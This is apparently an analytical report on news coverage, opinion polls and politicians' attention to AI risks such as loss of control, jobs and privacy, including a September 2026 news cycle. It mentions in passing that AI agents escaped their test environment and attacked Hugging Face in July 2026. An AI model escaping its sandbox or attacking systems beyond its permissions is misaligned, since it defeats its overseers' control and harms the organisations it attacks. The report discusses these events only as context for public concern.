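In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tried to cover the whole range of AI risks. They collected English-language articles from news sites in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to sort each harm into one of seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. When they checked the model against 300 harms they had sorted by hand, it scored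 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned a category. One article can count in several.

| Category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
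| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Loss of control has no category of its own. Active loss of control, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, counts under system safety, as do chatbot mistakes. That category appeared in 19% of articles across all six countries, so active loss of control probably appeared in far fewer. Passive loss of control belongs under human-computer interaction, which also includes people relying too much on chatbots and appeared in only 9% of articles.

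Privacy and security appeared in about 15% of articles, and the differences between countries could be due to chance. The share for privacy alone could be higher or lower, because the category includes security flaws in AI systems but leaves out malicious surveillance, which counts as misuse. The socioeconomic category, at 36%, covers job losses and inequality but also pollution, weak regulation and concentrated power. The study counted only harms, so it doesn't measure coverage of economic benefits.

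In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning news sites emphasised different AI risks. Right-leaning sites mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles, compared with 37% on left-leaning sites. Right-leaning sites mentioned misuse more (43% against 36%), by which they often meant that officials or companies would use AI to spread left-wing views. Allaham and colleagues did not count the themes within system safety coverage, but in their examples, left-leaning sites wrote about unreliable models and weak safeguards, while right-leaning sites wrote about extinction and losing control over civilisation.

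The right-leaning group was also small, with roughly 460 articles, 116 of them from one site, NewsBusters. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

Opinion pages differ from news pages because outsiders write many of the articles and editors choose among them. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published up to October 2023 and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Three coders divided up the texts and judged whether each one's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or no risk. Only 11 pieces concerned long-term risk, while 31 concerned short-term risk and 32 concerned none. The newspapers published many more opinion pieces on AI from January 2023,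 just after ChatGPT's release, and pieces on short-term risk increased the most.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. Politicians, campaigning organisations and computer scientists wrote none. One mathematician was responsible for four of the pieces, so the subject depends on very few people. Bruinsma and colleagues also grouped the pieces by topic, with six on the economy and five on the labour market. They had no group for privacy, although some pieces on risk raised "concerns about integrity". "Integrity" here probably translates the Swedish *integritet*, which often means privacy.

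*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the largest collection, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter users. The researchers used a program to group words that occur in similar contexts and then labeled each group, rather than sorting articles into categories.

Their newspaper groups include "Job Replacement", "Labor Costs" and "X-risk Campaigns", whose typical words include "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The groups they labelled "Existential Risk" and "Surveillance" come from Twitter, but they published only a selection of their groups, so this doesn't show that newspapers neglected either subject. They also didn't calculate each topic's share of coverage. They found that newspapers wrote relatively more about the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, which fits the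 press's reliance on product news. Twitter users wrote relatively more about issues such as European law.

Anthis and colleagues also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, who tended to stress either the moral benefits of AI or its moral risks, and seldom both. The researchers warn that part of a message can get lost as it spreads. If a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and governments should therefore regulate the industry, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. A headline writer with room for eight words is likely to leave out the call for regulation too.

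These results cannot be combined into one figure for loss of control, because the Swedish "long-term risk" category covers any hypothetical danger, and the Swedish pieces on the economy include optimistic ones that Allaham and colleagues would have excluded. Allaham and colleagues' figures do support a rough order for 2022 to 2024. Articles about AI's harms covered economic, social and environmental damage nearly twice as often as the whole category that contains active loss of control, and they covered privacy somewhat less often than that category.

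### The coverage of September 2026

The dangers of AI led the American news in mid-September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown. On 14 September, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, told viewers to be "extremely worried" and described the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonilla (2026) reports in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that AI was the top story on ABC, NBC and CBS that evening.

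The story had nearly everything an editor looks for, including a recent attack, famous people and an insider who had left. The next day, 15 September, it also had conflict, and ABC's David Muir began with President Trump rejecting the warnings as a hoax. The news that night was a disagreement between powerful people rather than a discovery about AI, much as Bennett's theory would predict.

The story also included a numerical forecast. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes Muir on a former researcher's estimate of a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade". *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) seems to use the same estimate with an earlier deadline. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, six years after the date in the headline. Such an error is easy to miss because nobody can check the forecast.

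That column was one of four pieces on the subject that The Irish Times published in six days, starting with *Will AI kill us all?* (2026). These pieces are an example of media interest, but the size of the surge in coverage is unknown because there is no known count of articles from September 2026 and the content studies end in 2023 or 2024. Much of the available information about the American broadcasts also comes from critics, who quoted the most dramatic lines.

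The American technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that the coverage misdirected attention from a deadlier problem, which is that regulators no longer function. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that the whole news cycle was based on baseless comments by company heads and the feelings of a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic. He argued that reporters had repeated the industry's claims without asking for evidence and neglected pollution, harm to workers and the automation of systems that already treat people badly.

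French and British pieces, and another Irish one, made similar complaints. *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), a column for the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, described a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry. The Irish piece, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), argued that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help companies raise money. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) objected to the choice of experts. Ball wrote that most predictions by people in AI had been wrong and that working in the industry made them less reliable commentators.

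Ball's objection is reasonable for forecasts, since people who build a technology may overrate its power, but it is weaker for incidents, because insiders have records of what their systems did. Bode's case also has gaps. He accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness, but none of the broadcasts that Fox News quoted included that claim. He also listed as false the idea that software had "slipped its leash", although OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in July. He accepted that a "recent spate" of hacks by AI agents had prompted the researcher's warning. Prévost called the researcher a whistleblower from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so four months may understate his experience.

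Critics on the right attacked the same broadcasts. Bonilla, writing for NewsBusters, a conservative media monitor, accused the "Elitist Media" of apparently campaigning for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. The Fox News column complained that broadcasters preferred to scare people about the future: "Forecasts, not facts." From 2022 to 2024, by contrast, Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning sites had carried warnings of extinction. Fox's own programmes were no more neutral, according to the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026). In a piece titled *Fox News*, its writer summarised 20 hours of the network's output that week and concluded that it was defending the AI industry.

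Bode and Bonilla disagree about almost everything else, but both thought reporters were serving the AI companies' interests. Neither showed that anyone had coordinated the coverage. Newsrooms' ordinary habits are enough to explain why competitors chose the same story on the same evening, and would have produced much the same headlines whether or not the companies were sincere.

Defenders of the coverage can fairly say that reporters had evidence, because the incidents were documented. Hugging Face had reconstructed the July attack from its own records, and Tyrangiel described it on air before Guthrie raised "apocalyptic outcomes". But those records do not justify the 10% figure, because what some agents did over five days cannot show how likely a future system is to kill everyone. The broadcasters put a well-supported event and a speculative forecast into one story and gave viewers little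 help in judging how far the first supported the second.

Some journalists soon began to examine the coverage itself. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), from the public radio programme On the Media, aimed to explain what its producers called a "feverish debate". In the last of the four Irish pieces, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Hugh Linehan (2026) wrote that media coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Who to believe depends on the kind of claim. For the July attack, readers can compare what the victim and the developer disclosed. There is no such record for extinction, so a reporter who repeats a probability needs to say who estimated it, by what date, and on what grounds.

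## What AI risks worry the public most, and do politicians follow?

According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of the 1,277 US adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. Several other AI polls from the same weeks don't give a single ranking of fears. Loss of control ranked level with job losses or behind misuse, depending on which risks people had to compare. Earlier in the year, far fewer people worried about human extinction than about privacy.

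### Control beside jobs, misuse and privacy

On 24–28 September, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that most people also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

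Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between growth and control. Few people would say that AI should escape human control, and those who wanted control may have had different dangers in mind, such as a system that resists shutdown or a bank that lets software refuse loans. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who mentioned the film *Terminator* but worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A teacher in Utah said that the government had to protect privacy, which is not among the six goals in their article.

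Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse) and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so (loss of control). A third is a large share for a risk that the organiser of the Paris summit had associated with science fiction 19 months earlier. The question covered only harm to humanity, and the share choosing misuse might have been larger if scams and fake videos had been mentioned.

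In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026, 83% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, and 84% about its effect on misinformation. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. But YouGov asked about technology in general, so people could have been thinking of phones and social media rather than AI. Extinction is also a much more extreme outcome than loss of control, which can happen without anyone dying. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer escaped their test environment but killed no one.

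A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that a larger share of Americans than in past years expected AI to reduce the total number of US jobs within a decade (Gallup, 2026). In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven percentage points from 2025 (Saad, 2026).

Pollsters rarely ask about passive loss of control, the slow kind that comes from overreliance on AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers a closely related question. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide, with nobody checking, who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient is treated first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not allow AI any part in it. People clearly reject a formal handover, but passive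 loss of control can happen without one, for example when a parole officer officially supervises an AI system but approves everything it recommends.

The best comparison outside the United States is a poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common concerns, and that many respondents described AI "taking control". The poll preceded the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have caused this fear. People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by those in France, the UK and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, and GZERO Media links their optimism to hopes of growth and opportunity. India's decision to build its summit around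 shared benefits therefore matched public opinion there.

### How wording changes the answer

Public First also polled 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline goes further than the poll, because someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

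In a poll three months earlier by the magazine The Argument, a much smaller share, 27% of 3,008 registered voters, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table compares these results with YouGov's. The oldest survey, from 2023, covered 20,810 adults.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
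| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | How concerned they were that "a technology" will do so | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | How likely human extinction from AI is | 27% likely |
| Anadolu Agency, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
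| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The two highest figures come from September, so some of the difference probably reflects the news. The wording must also account for a good deal of it. A person who calls extinction likely has to more or less expect it, whereas "could potentially threaten" requires only that a threat be possible, and humanity might survive it. Answers about being "concerned" are also hard to interpret, because two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% might answer differently. One might be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, and the other not concerned because 1% is so low.

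The number of options in a poll also affects the results. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing down than for stopping.

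Gallup and Quinnipiac differ in a similar way on whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup lets people answer that it does equal amounts of both. In 2026, 52% chose that answer and 39% said more harm. Quinnipiac, which asked about day-to-day life, didn't offer a middle answer, so many people who see both sides had to pick one. It found that 53% said more harm and 34% said more good.

Pollsters can also get a different result by asking about risk to a different group. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. A risk to society is largely a risk to average Americans, so the 14-point gap reflects how people picture risk more than what they expect AI to do.

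Some poll questions come closer to the choices governments face. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to keep its lead over other countries, and 23% said the reverse. Both questions include a trade-off, but a vague one. Slower development sounds less painful than a lost job or a smaller pension, and neither poll asked how large a loss people would accept.

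### Whether worry has grown

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including one of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

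Pew found almost the same level of public concern about AI in its surveys before and after the Paris summit in February 2025, so the organisers were not following a fall in concern when they gave safety less room. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, so people may have been thinking of chatbots at school or fake pictures rather than loss of control.

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is closer to loss of control. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned about this, compared with 46% in April. Concern grew during 2025 (YouGov, 2025), before any AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Liberals account for much of the change since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives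 it went from 45% to 44%.

Conservatives may have held steady partly because President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. If so, voters were following a politician rather than leading one. Liberals may also have become more worried because a president they distrust was in charge of regulating a powerful technology. We can't tell these explanations apart from two percentages. Other polls also show a divide between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll, whose sample included 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

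The September news seems to have barely changed general opinion of AI. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since the poll began asking the question in March, but the margin of error was 3 percentage points, so chance could account for the whole rise. Quinnipiac's result on whether AI does more harm or good had also hardly changed since March. People may have come to fear a new danger without changing their overall view of AI, which half of them already disliked.

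Comparisons between different pollsters are less reliable than any of these trends, and Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC found 64% in September. YouGov polls people who have volunteered for its panel, so the gap more likely reflects a difference in method than a fall in concern during a summer in which AI agents attacked a company. In YouGov's poll, 2% said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in AP-NORC's.

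### Few voters put AI first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain adds that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high, so only about 2% did both. That means about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Both estimates are rough because the poll figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity evidently did little to make people treat it as a political priority.

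One explanation is that people say "likely" to a pollster without really believing it. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought instead that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worried that AI, too, would come to matter to voters only through a crisis.

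AI ranks very differently in Public First's survey. Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. The survey ran at about the same time as The Argument's poll, but it covered 15 countries and its question was about the future. Voters can reasonably expect AI to be a major problem by 2031 and still base their 2026 vote on food prices.

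People who talk freely about AI don't necessarily start with the risks that pollsters list. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about AI in open conversation, then grouped their answers by topic. The second most-mentioned topic was "information integrity and bias", which covers accuracy, fake media and slanted answers. Respondents discussed it at length and rather negatively. Because the interviewer asked about AI directly, the results show what people associate with AI, not whether they would mention it if asked about the country's problems.

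Politicians have considerable freedom on AI because the issue decides few people's votes. If 80% of voters want humans to keep control of AI but only 6% would base their vote on any AI issue, a senator who ignores the 80% may lose very few votes.

### Who leads and who follows

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether politicians pay attention to AI after the public does. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he used 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*. He identified three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth, the competition frame as a contest with China, and the ethics frame as a source of social problems such as bias, inequality and threats to safety.

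He then turned the messages into series over time and used a method called vector autoregression, which tests whether past values of one series help to predict another. A simplified version for two groups is:

C(t) = a + b × C(t−1) + g × P(t−1) + error

Here C(t) is how much Congress talks about AI in a given period, and C(t−1) and P(t−1) are how much Congress and the public talked about it in the period before. *a* is a constant, and *b* measures Congress's tendency to keep discussing the same topics. If *g* is clearly above zero, knowing how much the public talked about AI earlier improves the prediction of how much Congress talks about it next.

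Schiff found that public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress, and that this was the strongest link among the public, the press and policymakers. This is a little surprising, because technology policy is usually left to experts, and because Barberá and colleagues, whom Schiff cites, had found across 100 policy topics that the general public did not lead Congress. But the link appeared only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, and there was no sign that Congress followed when they raised its ethical implications.

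Congress did discuss ethics. By Schiff's counts, 28% of its messages on AI used the ethics frame, about the same share as used the innovation frame. Among the public, 5% used the ethics frame and 19% the innovation frame. Since ethics was relatively more common in Congress than among the public, members probably got the subject from elsewhere, perhaps from researchers or campaign groups. The small number of messages isn't enough to explain why Schiff found no link for ethics, because he did find one for innovation, and Congress sent about as many messages on innovation (417) as on ethics (413).

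The study has limits as evidence about loss of control. Schiff put safety in the same frame as bias and human rights, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later. People who post about AI on Twitter are also not representative of voters. Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, because a third factor could explain why one group's attention follows another's. For instance, after an event like the Hugging Face breach, the public might react within hours and Congress a week later, both in response to the same news.

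In 2026, President Trump and most of the public disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, while in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. His own voters were more divided over what to do. In the Politico poll, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 44% favored a pause, while 40% favored continuing.

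The Democrats had not gained much from this. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would do better on AI, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. But much of that support may have come from people who would have answered "neither" if they could. A party with no advantage on an issue has less reason to campaign on it, though it also has a chance to gain one.

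### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, described AI as a newly prominent issue in the campaign. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills they blamed on data centres.

Neither loss of control nor privacy is on that list, although AP-NORC's respondents considered human control as important as protecting workers. A candidate can promise to oppose a data centre in the district, and voters see their electricity bill every month, but it is harder to promise voters in one district that AI agents will stay inside their test environments. The list also fits Schiff's finding that politicians respond when the public talks about the economic side of AI.

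AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer. This fits the low ranking voters gave AI in June. Yet Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, partly because pro-safety campaign groups had done well and industry groups had done poorly.

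Any such law would need Trump's signature, but Congress can investigate without it. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democrats will choose the subjects of those hearings from January 2027. Democratic voters are more worried about AI than Republican voters, but Democratic candidates mostly promised action on jobs, bills and children.

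## Does presenting loss of control as distant reduce attention to it?

Loss of control sounded remote compared with the jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots that candidates talked about in 2026. Officials had encouraged that impression. Before the Paris summit, for example, Bouverot said there was no evidence of the risk "today".

Calling a danger distant can reduce attention to it for good or bad reasons. A government may sensibly decide that the danger can wait, and simple arithmetic shows when it can. But people may also neglect a danger because they can't picture it. In experiments, warnings of extinction have moved people less than warnings about jobs or the environment, though the experiments haven't shown that distance is the reason.

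### What "distant" can mean

The best-known account of psychological distance, or how far off something feels, is construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a 2010 review. They argued that people think more abstractly about an event the further it is from their own here and now. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to someone else, or is uncertain. In one of their early experiments, people who imagined reading a science fiction book next year were more likely to describe it as broadening their horizons, while those who imagined reading it tomorrow more often chose "flipping pages".

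The theory predicts that people will judge distant events by aims and values rather than practical details, not that they will ignore such events. People might therefore agree strongly that humans should keep control of AI, as eight in ten Americans did in September 2026, and still take little interest in who should test a model or what the tests should measure.

Later research has weakened the theory. Soderberg and colleagues (2015) pooled 267 experiments and found that distance had medium-sized effects on abstract thinking. But when Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted for journals' preference for positive results, they concluded that the earlier work had substantially overestimated both the effects and the evidence for them. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) repeated earlier experiments on whether distance changes moral judgements. Distance in time made no systematic difference. Social distance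 changed judgements as the theory predicts, but prompting people to think abstractly had the opposite of the predicted effect.

Climate campaigners tried for years to make global warming feel closer so that people would act. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute found that most people already saw climate change as close, and that evidence was mixed on whether making it feel closer led people to act. So it is not well established that people care less about later risks as a general rule, and claims about AI need their own evidence.

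Someone who calls loss of control distant may mean any of four things. They may mean that it would happen later, as Bengio and colleagues implied in February 2026 when they wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. They may mean that it is unlikely at any date, which is the sense of "far-fetched" in the Tech Policy Press piece. They may also mean that it is abstract, so people can't picture what would happen, or that it would happen to others, such as a software company or a foreign country.

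A danger can be distant in one of these ways and close in the rest. Retirement is decades away for a young worker, but it is likely and easy to picture. Passive loss of control is abstract even if it has already begun. The Hugging Face breach was recent, certain and well documented, but it happened to a company that most voters had probably never heard of. The breach made the danger easier to imagine but gave little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

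Many Americans consider the danger likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. Neither figure refers to a particular timeframe, so respondents may have considered these outcomes likely but far off. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

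### How a late risk drops out of a four-year term

If loss of control has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 4% for a four-year term of government and 26% for thirty years. A minister who considers only the current term therefore counts less than a sixth of the thirty-year risk. If loss of control cannot happen in the next ten years, the chance that it happens during the term is zero.

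Governments also give later harms less weight through discounting. The British Treasury has long used a standard rate of 3.5% a year to compare policies, so a harm valued at 100 that occurs in thirty years counts as about 36 today (100 / 1.035^30). Part of the rate reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future. Another part allows for catastrophes that would wipe out a policy's benefits, so officials already give the future slightly less weight because disaster is possible.

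The table combines the two calculations for dangers that begin at different times. Its last column shows the chance that the harm first occurs in each year, multiplied by the harm's discounted value and summed over thirty years.

| When the 1% yearly risk begins | Chance within the four-year term | Chance within thirty years | Expected harm at today's value (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.9% | 26.0% | 16.4 |
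| In three years | 1.0% | 23.8% | 14.0 |
| In ten years | 0% | 18.2% | 9.3 |

Even after discounting for the delay, a danger that begins in ten years has more than half the weight of one that has already begun. Only someone who looks no further than the next election would give it no weight.

Shorter forecasts therefore make the most difference to politicians. If experts move the start of the danger from ten years away to three, the chance of disaster within thirty years rises by about a third, but the chance within a politician's current term rises from zero to a risk that a minister might have to answer for. The estimate that made headlines in September 2026 was a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Spread evenly, that is over 1% a year, or at least 4% in a term that starts now. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it put the danger within the working lives of the politicians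 who heard it.

A danger that can't arrive during a government's term may still require work during it, because preparations take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on the most capable models until August 2026. If a government needs five years to set up a system of inspection and the danger begins in ten, it has to start within five years. If the forecast shortens to three years, the government is already two years late. In the example, a safeguard that halved the danger beginning in ten years would be worth about 4.6 today, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that, though voters would see no benefit before the next election.

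Waiting can also make sense, because AI changes quickly and a government that writes rules ten years early may aim them at the wrong technology. This is a better reason to delay detailed technical standards than to delay training inspectors or collecting incident reports, which would be useful under most forecasts.

### AI on the World Economic Forum's lists

The World Economic Forum surveys experts each year for its *Global Risks Report*. They rate how severe each of more than 30 risks would be over the next two years and over the next ten. One of the risks is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

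| Edition | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank | Risks ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 6 | 34 |
| 2025 | 31 | 6 | 33 |
| 2026 | 30 | 5 | 33 |

The same experts rank AI near the bottom of their list of risks for the next two years and near the top of their list for the next ten. Officials could cite these rankings to justify either leaving AI alone or making it a priority, depending on how far ahead they plan.

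The AI category covers any harm that AI does to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so these ranks don't measure views on loss of control itself. The Forum lists misinformation separately, which means that one of the most immediate harms to which AI contributes does not raise AI's own rank. Misinformation came first on the two-year lists of 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026.

AI's two-year rank hardly changed between the 2024 list, which looked ahead to 2026, and the 2026 list, which looked ahead to 2028. If the experts expect serious trouble around a fixed date, AI should climb the two-year list as that date approaches. Three editions are too few to tell whether it will, or whether experts simply use "ten years" for dangers they take seriously but can't date. All three surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026.

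### Which messages make people willing to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The aim was to find which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

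The method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. In a simple version, a message's score is the share of times people pick it as best minus the share of times they pick it as worst. If 100 people see a message in a set of four, and 40 pick it as best and 10 as worst, it scores 0.3. A message that 15 of them pick as best and 45 as worst scores −0.3.

Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it in their summary as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and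 fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A message can score low in such a test and still have an effect, because even someone who found all four convincing had to name one as the weakest. People who rank extinction last may also care about it a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes a preliminary study in which most participants judged human extinction to be very bad and wanted governments to spend money on preventing it.

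Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, describes the results. After participants read about harms from AI, the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

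The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the scores relative to the strongest topic. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the scores do not establish that environmental messages produce seven times as many campaigners.

Extinction did poorly in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so the result is probably not peculiar to one questionnaire. The tests differed much more on which topics did best. Jobs came first in the United States but far behind the environment in Britain. However, the American test had no environmental theme and the British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions, so either ranking might have had a different winner if the researchers had included more topics.

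The kind of harm that concerns people most may also differ from the one that moves them to act. In its *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network, a group that follows opposition to AI, cited research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. The network therefore expected warfare to be the most likely cause of protest. If its summary and the LessWrong post describe the same research, the trial gives reason to doubt that inference, because environmental harm ranked highest for willingness to act.

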